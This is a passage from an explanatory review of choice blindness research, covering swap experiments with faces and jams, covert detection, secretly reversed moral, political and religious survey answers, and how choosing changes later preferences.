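If shoppers don't mention the swap when given a last chance to speak up, that is weaker evidence that they missed it than it seems, because a shopper who had noticed would have to admit to keeping quiet and to having just praised the wrong jam.

Vogel's experiment is harder to explain by politeness. Participants accepted 77% of ordinary swaps but rejected most faces when the cursor misbehaved, so they were willing to press the button when something seemed wrong. They also did this on a computer, which is easier than contradicting someone across a table. Vogel and colleagues cite several studies in which people who care more about making a good impression were no more likely to miss swaps.

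Trust in the experimenter does matter, though. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, had 77 students in Chile choose between faces on a computer, which swapped their choice on trials 7, 10 and 14. The students justified each choice by clicking on a feature such as "Eyes" or "Nose", or clicked a button to report that they had chosen the other face. After trial 8, some of them saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher then spent three minutes fixing the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. A control group saw no error.

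On trial 7, before these meetings, the three groups caught between 11% and 15% of the swaps. On trial 10, the students who had met the incompetent researcher caught 44%, compared with 11% for those who had met the competent one and 13% for the control group. By trial 14 the difference was no longer statistically significant (30%, 15% and 29%, in the same order). Each group had only 24 to 27 students, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but Marchant and colleagues found the same tendency in two further experiments, in which people got an impression of the laboratory or the experimenter before they started. Students clicked the button on less than 5% of ordinary trials, and meeting the incompetent researcher had no detectable effect on that rate, so they weren't just clicking more freely.

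Marchant and colleagues think participants weigh a hazy memory of their choice against a strong expectation that experimenters don't mix things up. If they remember choosing one face and the experimenter presents another, it is reasonable for them to doubt their memory, until the experimenter turns out to be unreliable. But the results would look much the same if participants had noticed the swaps all along and only felt free to report them once the experimenter had shown himself incompetent.

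### Inattention

People can miss swaps even when they look at the pictures, though barely looking might explain some misses. In an early computer version of the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 18 participants, who looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining their choices but detected only 37% of the swaps. Looking at a face doesn't guarantee remembering it, however, and Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people would spot the swaps at once if told to look for them. That may have been too optimistic, because Vogel and colleagues report that in a later experiment by their group, people explicitly told to detect swaps still missed some.

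The way people attend to their own choice may matter more than how long they look. Marchant and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Claire Petitmengin and colleagues used an elicitation interview, which guides people back through how they made a decision. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it. The interview may have helped them retrieve something they already knew, or fixed the chosen face in their memory by making them review it. Either way, people can often catch a swap if someone first helps them think about their choice, which they don't normally do unprompted.

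### Noticing without saying so

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi and colleagues (2025) make the most serious challenge to the original interpretation. They argue that many participants notice the wrong outcome but carry on regardless, which they call covert detection. In their first experiment, 41 people in Germany chose which of two color photographs they thought had scored higher in a contest. On eight of 30 trials, the program showed them the photograph they had not chosen for five seconds, then asked them to explain their choice. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs.

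Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. They later identified 84% on the sheet, while wrongly picking only about 3% of the other pairs. They missed only 7% of the swaps both times. Ten people said nothing during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others who had not mentioned some swaps mostly thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program was faulty.

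One participant reacted to a swapped picture with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had also made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew the reasons weren't their own, so this isn't confabulation, but a researcher with only a transcript couldn't tell the difference.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the card trick, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but identified only 43% on the sheet. They later picked out 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported (29%), compared with 115 of 138 (83%) in the first experiment. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all unreported swaps without saying so. But most of those swaps involved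 the color photographs, which were much easier to remember, and the estimate for faces alone is less than a third.

That lower figure is also uncertain. Participants picked out only 53% of the face swaps that they had reported aloud, so the sheet clearly misses many that people noticed. Suppose they were equally likely to pick out swaps they had noticed silently, and picked the rest by mistake 9% of the time, as they did with genuine choices. To pick out 20 of the 68, they would have had to notice about 32, or nearly half. On the other hand, someone who has just learned about the swaps might remember choosing one face and explaining another, and only then realize what had happened, as Grassi and colleagues acknowledge.

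The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils were wider after swaps than after genuine choices, whether or not the participant said anything. Grassi and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that participants detected swaps they did not report.

The Lund researchers who discovered choice blindness had already seen something similar. In his 2015 thesis, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Philip Pärnamets compared people's eye movements and pupils when they did and didn't detect a swap, and reported objective markers of detection. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 study by Pärnamets and others found that pupils widened after unreported swaps, though less than after reported ones. The Lund group took this as a sign of mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap.

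So the two groups mostly agree on how pupils respond but disagree about what the response means. Pupil size alone can't settle this, because the brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. The participants' own accounts are better evidence, and they are hard to dismiss in the case of the color photographs. Before the researchers explained anything, 30 of the 41 participants had mentioned that their selections had changed. In the experiment with faces, only about half had.

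It is also unclear how much of this carries over to the card trick. Someone at a keyboard can blame a wrong picture on pressing the wrong key, but someone who pointed at a photograph has to conclude either that they misremember or that the experimenter is deceiving them. Grassi and colleagues expect covert detection in both settings, for different reasons. They are probably right that it happens in both, but nobody can calculate from their figures how many of the 2005 participants noticed the swap and kept quiet.

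### Why detection rates vary

| Experiment | Choice | Reported at the time | Any sign of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces on cards | 13% | 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jams | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Teas | 14% | 32% |
| Vogel and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 23% | – |
| Marchant and colleagues | Faces on a screen | about 20% | – |
| Grassi and colleagues | Color photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |
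| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

Repetition partly explains the high rates at the bottom of the table. Grassi's first experiment had eight swaps instead of three, and although only 24% of participants reported the first swap, reports became more common as the swaps went on. Using a screen doesn't by itself explain the high rates, because two other experiments on screens had rates closer to those of the card trick.

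In both of Grassi's experiments, people were also more likely to report a swap if they had been sure of their original choice. Grassi and colleagues cite other studies that support this. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps, and people caught almost all changes to their answers about whether they had done things like cheating in an exam. People detect fewer swaps when days pass between the choice and the swap. When researchers reverse people's answers to moral and political questions, those with strong views are more likely to notice.

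Offering money or gifts has been less effective at helping people notice swaps. Participants in Grassi's first experiment who thought that correct answers would improve their chances in a raffle detected no more swaps than the others, and offering shoppers gifts didn't help either. People can apparently want to choose well without having a firm preference. Hall and colleagues accept that there are limits, and say that anyone would notice going home from their wedding with a stranger.

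### What a missed swap shows

People who miss a swap, rather than noticing it and keeping quiet, either did not check what they were given against a stored answer or had too weak a memory to outweigh their trust in the experimenter. They seem to assume that the photograph in their hand is the one they pointed to, and they have little reason to doubt it, because outside the laboratory it almost always is.

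When people are asked to confirm their recorded answers, it matters little whether they miss an error or politely ignore it, because the error stays in the record either way. Suppose one record in ten is wrong, and people respond as they did in Vogel's experiment when the cursor behaved normally, accepting 77% of wrong outcomes and 98.4% of right ones. Of every 1,000 records, they would accept about 886 right ones and 77 wrong ones, so 8% of accepted records would be wrong, only slightly below the 10% before anyone checked. An objection would be more informative, since 61% of rejected records would be wrong.

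Missing a swap doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. A shopper may prefer cinnamon-apple to grapefruit for good reasons, and a minute later fail to compare the spoonful she is tasting with the one she liked. The participants who mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman evidently had a reason for their original choice. People's confidence in their choices also predicts which swaps they report, which it shouldn't if all choices were equally arbitrary.

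A missed swap is some evidence that a preference was weak, because people catch more swaps when they are sure of their choice. But someone with a strong preference could also miss a swap because they remember faces poorly. To find out whether a choice was arbitrary, a researcher would have to wait until the person had forgotten their first answer, offer the same pair again without a swap, and see whether they made the same choice.

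## Reversed answers on moral and political questions

Most people care more about surveillance or taxes than about a stranger's face, and they have had longer to form opinions about them. Failing to notice a swapped photograph may therefore reveal little about how firmly people hold their moral and political views. To test this, the Lund researchers ran opinion surveys in which they secretly reversed statements or moved marks on a scale.

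### A moral survey with reversed statements

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements on two pages. Participants rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

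The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered another set with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. They then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Their ratings were unchanged, but two of the three statements were now reversed. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter also repeated the position to them ("so you do agree that..."), which made a reversal hard to overlook.

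Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, mostly on the spot, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Hall and colleagues had expected people to correct more reversals on concrete issues than on abstract principles, which leave more room for exceptions, but the rates were similar (50% and 44%).

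People accepted reversals of strong answers as well as lukewarm ones. On average, the reversals they accepted moved their position by 4.4 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice the reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had answered 1 or 9. Reversing an extreme answer also moves it further, so people may have noticed because of the size of the change rather than the strength of their view.

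Participants had also said how strong their moral opinions were in general, but their answers did not predict whether they noticed the reversals. So asking people how sure they are of a particular answer is probably more useful than asking whether they have strong convictions.

Only some of the reversed statements were strict opposites of the originals. If it is wrong to forbid monitoring, for example, the government must permit it. But another pair called it "deplorable" or "commendable" to harbor immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. Someone can consistently reject both descriptions, so a participant who accepted that reversal hadn't necessarily contradicted herself. If loose opposites explained the results, people should have accepted them more often than strict ones. Hall and colleagues found no such differences between statements, but with only about 34 usable reversals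 per statement, they could have detected only large ones.

### Arguing for the other side

Participants' explanations are better evidence that they had adopted the opposite position. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and estimated where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale. For accepted reversals, their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the position the participant now appeared to hold, compared with 0.59 for genuine answers. The more extreme a participant's original answer was, the more strongly they argued for the other side. Fifty-three percent of participants argued unequivocally against their original view in at least one explanation.

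Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions, since that would mean about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also hesitate to blame the rating scale, because participants defended the reversed positions so convincingly. They suggest that people are more flexible than their ratings imply. Hall told Scientific American that ordinary questionnaires poorly reflect how complex people's attitudes are.

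This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A participant who thinks she favored monitoring may recall reasons for it that she believed all along. But people may also be good at finding arguments for any answer they believe is theirs. *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, Hall's report on a later project, describes people who solved logic problems and were then shown a different answer as if it were their own. They often came up with an explanation of how they had reached it. Few people have long-held sympathies on both sides of a logic problem, so at least some of these arguments must have been new.

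The same report describes experiments in which people evaluated arguments about reasoning problems, including some of their own that the researchers had attributed to someone else. More than half of those who didn't recognize their own argument rejected it. People are apparently more lenient toward a position when they think it is theirs, which would make them less likely to reject a reversed answer presented as their own.

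### Voting intentions in Sweden

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether altered answers could influence a decision that people were about to make. They surveyed people in Malmö and Lund who intended to vote, during the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then rated their agreement with 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as higher gasoline taxes.

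The experimenter watched 113 of the participants answer and filled in a matching sheet for each that favored the other side. When they handed over the survey, he placed his notebook on top of it, and the false sheet stuck over their real answers. Another 47 people kept their own answers as a control group.

The experimenter altered 6.8 answers per person on average and asked people to justify about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of those, and 47% corrected none. Only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than others, and larger alterations were no easier to catch than smaller ones.

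The experimenter and the participant then counted the answers that favored each coalition. Despite the corrections, 92% of participants ended up with a total that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues admit that this is partly obvious, since the participants had watched the counting and anyone who had let the individual answers stand had to accept the total. For the same reason, asking someone to endorse a summary of their answers does not independently check those answers.

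Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. The mark moved an average of 15.9 mm toward the side favored by the false total, compared with 1.7 mm toward the side favored by the true total in the control group. The shift was larger when the false total was more lopsided.

### Who was open to changing sides

Hall and colleagues' headline figure is that 48% of the manipulated group were willing to consider changing coalitions, whereas polls at the time found only about 10% of voters undecided. The 48% combines four groups, whose rounded shares add up to 47%:

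| Voting intention before | Voting intention after | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition | The other coalition | 10% |
| One coalition | Undecided | 19% |
| Undecided | One coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

Only 10%, or about 11 people, switched sides. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. Another 12% were undecided both before and after their answers were altered, so the alteration may have had no effect on them. In all, 18% were undecided before the experimenter changed anything, well above the 10% in the polls. These volunteers, whose average age was 30, were evidently not typical of the electorate.

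A better measure of the effect is the 29% of participants who started out supporting a coalition and then moved to the other side or became undecided. They make up about a third of those who initially supported a coalition. This is still a striking result for a conversation about a one-page survey, and the control group's small average movement suggests that few of these participants would have changed position anyway.

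The movement was also uneven. The overall average was 15.9 mm, but the tenth of the group who switched sides moved 71 mm on average and account for about 7 mm of that figure. Those who became undecided account for another 5 mm, and many of the others barely moved. About half of the participants who weren't influenced said they had ignored the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. One was relieved to learn about the trick because it meant they were not a Social Democrat.

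Participants gave their final answer to a researcher who had just shown them a total favoring the other side, and some may have moved their mark to seem consistent with it. Hall and colleagues argue that the pressure worked the other way, because people had already stated a voting intention and would want to stick to it. Both kinds of pressure are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them. It also can't show whether anyone would have voted differently, since the researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards.

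### A different result in Argentina

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish study the week before Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff. Trained magicians surveyed 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they were asked about. Nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind, even after a count of their answers put them on the other candidate's side.

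The researchers also posted a version online, which 3,106 people completed. It showed participants four of their 12 answers and let them make changes. For 2,472 people, two of the four answers shown were false. They left 55% of the false answers unchanged. They also changed about 7% of their genuine answers, so a few of the apparent detections were probably ordinary changes of mind. At the end, 5% of them changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

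Several features of the online version may have made it less persuasive than the Swedish survey. The false answer was only slightly across the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, whatever people had originally answered. Participants didn't have to defend it aloud, and they didn't count up their answers themselves. The website told them that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the other candidate, which is easier to dismiss than a total they had helped to calculate.

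These features can't explain why voting intentions also stayed the same on the street, where participants gave reasons and watched the experimenter add up their answers. Part of the reason may be how the researchers asked about voting. The Swedes marked a point on a line, which could show even slight doubts, whereas the Argentines named a candidate. Naming a candidate would hide small shifts, but not people changing sides. If a tenth of the Argentines had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, there would be only a 0.5% chance that a group of 50 included no switchers.

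The link between the questions and the vote was also weaker in Argentina. In Sweden, the policies came from the coalitions' own platforms, so a total that favored the right meant agreeing with the right's proposals. Rieznik and colleagues had no detailed platforms to work from, so they chose statements that divided supporters and opponents of the outgoing president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who was not a candidate. Some participants said the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs, and others said they could never vote for the other party because of their strong feelings about it.

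The participants on the street in Buenos Aires were also older than the Swedes, with an average age of 42, and caught more of the alterations. The two studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The most plausible explanation is that the Argentines were choosing between two people they already associated with opposing camps, and a list of policy answers gave them little reason to reconsider.

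The online study provides better evidence of which answers people protect. Government and opposition supporters differed in how often they caught changes to eight of the 12 statements. Government supporters were better at catching changes on social programs and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters on accusations of corruption. These issues were central to each side's campaign. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to trick people about statements they agree with very strongly. That goes too far, because the Swedes missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme moral answers.

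### Lower confidence after a missed swap

Participants in the online study rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 before they could change it. Of the 816 people who left both false answers unchanged, 60% were less confident in both false answers than in either of the two genuine ones. If confidence were unrelated to the swaps, about one in six people would show this pattern by chance.

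Part of this difference arises because the false answers were always close to the midpoint, and people tend to be less confident in moderate answers. Rieznik and colleagues therefore compared them with genuine answers that were about as moderate. Average confidence was 74.2 for undetected false answers and 80.4 for genuine ones, and it was lower for the false answers on each of the 12 statements. They call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that the brain monitors people's explanations of their choices without their awareness.

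There are simpler explanations. Some participants may have noticed the false answers but not bothered to correct them, much as people in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* kept quiet about swapped photographs. Others may have reconsidered the statement and found that the answer on the screen didn't quite fit, which would make them less confident even if they had completely forgotten their original answer. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, people retained some trace of their original view.

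A six-point difference is too small to identify individual errors, because confidence in genuine answers also varies. It could still be useful across many records. If people reviewing their answers are consistently less confident than comparable people reviewing theirs, some of the answers may have been recorded incorrectly.

### American voters and a false middle position

Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, made people's answers look more moderate instead of switching them to the opposite side, as in the surveys above. During the week of the first 2016 presidential debate, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced". Participants marked each answer on a line with one candidate at each end. For 69 of the 122 people in the final sample, the experimenter pasted in a false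 sheet with many of the answers closer to the middle.

Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. For "experienced", one participant had marked a point 94% of the way toward Clinton, but the altered sheet showed 59%. He explained that both candidates had experience, Trump as a successful businessman and Clinton from her years in office. The experimenter then told almost everyone in this group that most of their answers were "open-minded", and 94% gave reasons for this. In the control group, 90% justified their real score.

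The label probably helped, because few people object to being called open-minded. One Clinton supporter said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate". Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have reacted differently if the experimenter had called them "wishy-washy".

The altered answers had no detectable effect on how participants then rated each candidate's competence as a leader. Participants in the manipulated group had just explained why they saw merit in both candidates, but they were if anything slightly more polarized than the control group. The average gap between their ratings of the two candidates was 53 points, compared with 48 in the control group.

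The New York sample was overwhelmingly pro-Clinton, so the researchers ran an online version with 498 Americans a few days before the election. They moved five answers toward the middle for each of 405 participants, who corrected 41% of the altered answers. Clinton and Trump supporters responded almost identically. They corrected an average of 2.3 and 2.4 answers respectively, and 71% and 73% of them gave reasons for the open-mindedness that the altered answers suggested.

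Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why people corrected more answers online. People are used to websites malfunctioning but not to marks moving on paper, so the New Yorkers had more reason to believe the marks were theirs. The online participants were also told to check their answers in case the order of the questions had influenced them, and they didn't have to defend each one aloud. If explaining an answer makes people more committed to it, asking for reasons could be a poor way to catch errors.

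The online study also found no significant change in which candidate people favored overall, but this is weaker evidence than the New York result. The researchers compared the two groups' average positions on a scale from Trump to Clinton. If the false answers had made everyone more moderate, Clinton and Trump supporters would have moved in opposite directions, and their shifts would have partly canceled out in the average.

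According to Hall, critics had predicted that choice blindness would be less common outside Sweden, where politics is relatively conciliatory. The team later tested more than 6,000 people during elections in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Sweden, and found it very prevalent in all four. The report gives no correction rates, so it doesn't show whether voters in some countries notice the reversed answers more often than voters in others.

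### Religious beliefs

McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, found choice blindness for religious beliefs too, which seem even less likely to change because many people learn them in childhood and share them with their families. They reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. In all three studies, a substantial share of participants accepted and justified the reversed answers. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice a reversal.

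The reversals also shifted religious attitudes measured afterwards toward the false answers, by more than one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation would move an average person past about 84% of the others. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had already shown with political issues that such changes can last at least a week after the experiment.

People can therefore be led to reverse their opinions on important questions as well as trivial ones. Many believers, for example, have doubts about life after death, and many atheists hope it exists. People with mixed feelings can find something to say for either answer.

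### Single answers and overall loyalties

| Study | Altered answers | Corrected | Overall political choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, moral survey | Principles and issues | 47% | – |
| Sweden, 2010 election | Policies | 22% | Moved 15.9 mm on a 100 mm line |
| Argentina, street | Political issues | 40% | Nobody switched candidates |
| Argentina, online | Political issues | 45% | No significant change |
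| United States, New York | Candidates' traits | 12% | No detectable change in competence ratings |
| United States, online | Candidates' traits | 41% | No significant change |

In all six surveys, people let more than half of the altered answers stand, but their overall political choice was much harder to change. Even in Sweden, where it changed most, only one person in ten switched sides. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the experimenters directly altered answers to individual questions but only gave people a reason to reconsider their vote. A fairer test would show someone who had just chosen Clinton a form marked for Trump. Most people would probably object at once, but these experiments didn't test that.

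One reason to expect people to object to a false vote is that they have more evidence to check it against. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, argues that people infer their own beliefs from the available evidence, much as they would infer someone else's. For a question about gasoline taxes, the mark on the form may be the only evidence they have. For a vote, they can also draw on past elections, arguments with relatives and a sense of which side they belong to. The Swedes who ignored the false total mentioned this kind of evidence. This would also explain the Argentines' better memory for their own side's main issues, which they had presumably heard and repeated throughout the campaign.

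A person can be firm about their vote without being firm about the policy answers that seem to go with it. The New Yorkers' preference between the candidates didn't change, even though most of them had just defended trait ratings they never gave. Adding up a person's views on separate issues isn't a reliable way to work out their vote either, since the Argentines kept their candidate even when the total favored the other one. Researchers who want to know how someone will vote should ask about the vote itself. When they ask about an issue such as gasoline taxes, they have to allow that the person may never have settled on a view.

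## How asking and explaining change later preferences

The Swedish voters who saw a false total marked their new voting intention minutes later, with the researcher still beside them. To find out whether such a shift lasts, researchers have to ask the original question again without a trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this with pairs of faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013).

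### Choosing between the same faces again

Forty people, most of them students, did the card-trick experiment as before, with three swaps in 15 pairs. Each time they explained a choice, they also rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then went through all 15 pairs again with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

When the experimenter hadn't swapped the faces, people chose the same face again 93% of the time, but after a swap they stuck with their original choice only 57% of the time. Among those who hadn't noticed the swap, this fell to 44%, so most of them now chose the face they had rejected a few minutes earlier. In the final ratings, people scored their original choice 1.2 points above the other face without a swap, but only 0.2 points above it after one. The gap shrank mostly because they rated the rejected face higher, while barely lowering their rating of the face they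 had first chosen.

The 44% is partly a result of selection. People with a weak preference are more likely to miss a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time anyway. The 57% doesn't have this problem, because it covers every swapped pair and the experimenter chose those pairs at random.

Participants who explained a swapped photograph also spent longer looking at it, and people tend to like things more as they see more of them. Johansson and colleagues tested whether this extra looking could explain the change in later preferences with another 40 people. Half went through the card trick without the ratings. The other half held one photograph from each of six pairs for ten seconds and always knew whether it was the one they had chosen.

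| What participants held | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| The face they had chosen, while explaining the choice | 83% |
| The swapped face, while explaining it as their choice | 62% |
| The face they had chosen, just looking | 88% |
| The face they had rejected, just looking | 78% |

Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure can't be the mechanism, because 62% is significantly lower than 78%. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak. Holding the rejected face lowered consistency by 22 points in the first group and 10 in the second, but each percentage comes from only 60 choices, which is too few to establish that the first drop was larger. Longer viewing may explain part of the effect.

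### How stable preferences can seem to change

Psychologists had believed for half a century that choosing something makes people like it more. Most of the evidence came from a method that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so attractive after all.

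Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Anna's liking for one painting is always 8 out of 10 and for another always 6, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low. One time in four, she rates the first too low and the second too high, so both get a 7. A researcher sees a tie and asks her to choose, and she takes the painting she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings average 8 for the chosen painting and 6 for the other.

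The chosen painting seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, although Anna likes both as much as before. She already liked the chosen painting more, but this showed only in her choice, not in her first ratings. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments with fixed preferences and got the same result. The false change was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts for real changes.

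Chen and Risen then demonstrated the problem with real people. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice couldn't have affected it, but their prints still moved apart by 1.75 places.

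In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose between the two rankings, and by 0.94 when they chose after both rankings (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have had some effect, but about half of the apparent change occurred even when the choice came too late to cause it.

Chen and Risen also offered a general mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. The error doesn't affect Anna's case or the experiments with the prints.

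The card trick avoids the problem because chance determines which face people believe they chose, so their belief doesn't depend on what they liked beforehand. To check this, Johansson and colleagues regrouped their trials by whether the participant had received the left or right face as the supposed choice. Participants later tended to prefer whichever face they had received.

Other researchers have corrected for the problem by comparing people who choose after the first rating with people who choose after both. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. It found no evidence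 of publication bias, which is journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out null ones. Choosing seems to change preferences, but less than psychologists used to think.

### False political answers a week later

In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues published two experiments on whether people keep a political answer falsely presented as their own, and whether explaining it makes them more likely to keep it. In the first, 140 people at Lund University rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, using a scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The tablet then displayed their answers to four of the statements. These covered higher gasoline taxes for city residents, subsidies for energy-efficient appliances, national control of schools, and free homework programs, according to an earlier report on the same experiment, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False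 Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016).

The tablet had moved two of the four answers across the midpoint, to a fairly clear position on the other side. Half the participants only had to acknowledge each answer, by reading the statement aloud and saying how far they agreed with it. The other half also had to explain why. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. A few minutes later, everyone rated the same statements again on paper, mixed with new ones. They did this again about a week later, before the researchers told them about the false answers.

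Participants corrected 48% of the false answers. Those who had to give reasons corrected 53%, and those who didn't corrected 44%. The gap was similar in the second experiment, with 232 people (56% and 46%). Neither gap was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how strong the original answers were and how confident people were in them. Still, having to explain an answer doesn't seem to make people worse at spotting that it is wrong.

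When people accepted a false answer, their later ratings moved toward it. These are the average shifts on a 100 mm scale, with both experiments combined:

| What participants did with the false answer | After a few minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged it | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Acknowledged and explained it | 30 mm | 20 mm |

A week later, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from people's original answers. Among the answers the tablet had not altered, 12% and 17% had crossed the midpoint.

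These comparisons have the same weakness as the 44% figure in the face experiment. People were more likely to accept a false answer if they had been unsure of their original one, and such answers may cross the midpoint even without being altered. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the participant corrected it. On that measure, altered answers had shifted by about 13 mm more than unaltered ones after a few minutes, and by about 5 mm more after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 12 mm and 7 mm.

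Participants accepted only about half of the altered answers. If the answers they corrected didn't move at all, the accepted ones must have moved about twice as far as the average, or 9 to 15 mm after a week. That is close to the figures in the table, so selection doesn't explain the lasting change.

The evidence that explaining a choice changes later preferences is weaker. Across all altered answers, participants who gave reasons shifted only about 3 mm further than those who didn't, and the difference wasn't significant in either experiment. Giving reasons may help some people catch the false answer but strengthen its effect on those who don't, so that the two effects partly cancel out. The extra corrections may instead have removed the firmest opinions from the explaining group, leaving people who were easier to influence.

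Strandberg and colleagues also timed the explanations in the second experiment, which took about a minute and a half on average. People who accepted a false answer didn't shift more if they talked for longer, but people who eventually corrected it shifted further toward it the longer they took. Some participants began to defend the false answer before they backtracked, and the researchers suspect that even this brief defense had an effect. But people who were already torn would also take longer to correct an answer, so the timing can't show that the defense caused the shift.

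The effect of a false choice between faces may fade faster. Sivén and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team found a shift in people's preferences for faces soon after a swap but none a week later. But the participants had learned about the swaps before they chose again, which gave them a reason to go back to their first choice.

### Learning one's own opinion from the record

Here too, the Lund researchers think that people infer their own opinions from the available evidence, an idea the psychologist Daryl Bem introduced in the 1960s as self-perception theory. Someone who sees on the tablet that she opposed the gasoline tax remembers filling in the survey and has no reason to suspect the tablet, so she infers that she is against the tax. When the experimenter asks why, she says that it would be unfair to people who need a car for work.

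She now has two pieces of evidence about her opinion: the mark on the screen and an argument in her own words. A week later she may have forgotten the mark but still remember the argument.

Her original opinion still affects her later answer, though. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine their memories of their first answer and the false one. If her first answer was 80 and the tablet showed 25, giving both equal weight would put her at 52.5. A few minutes after seeing the false answer, participants did shift, on average, by roughly half the distance that the tablet had moved their answers.

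Dissonance theory makes nearly the same predictions as self-perception. Someone who believes she chose a face she doesn't much like could feel uncomfortable and relieve the discomfort by liking it more. Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception because their early data showed no pupil widening after missed swaps, which suggested that people felt no conflict. That argument is weaker now, since later studies, including one from the same group, found that pupils do widen after unreported swaps.

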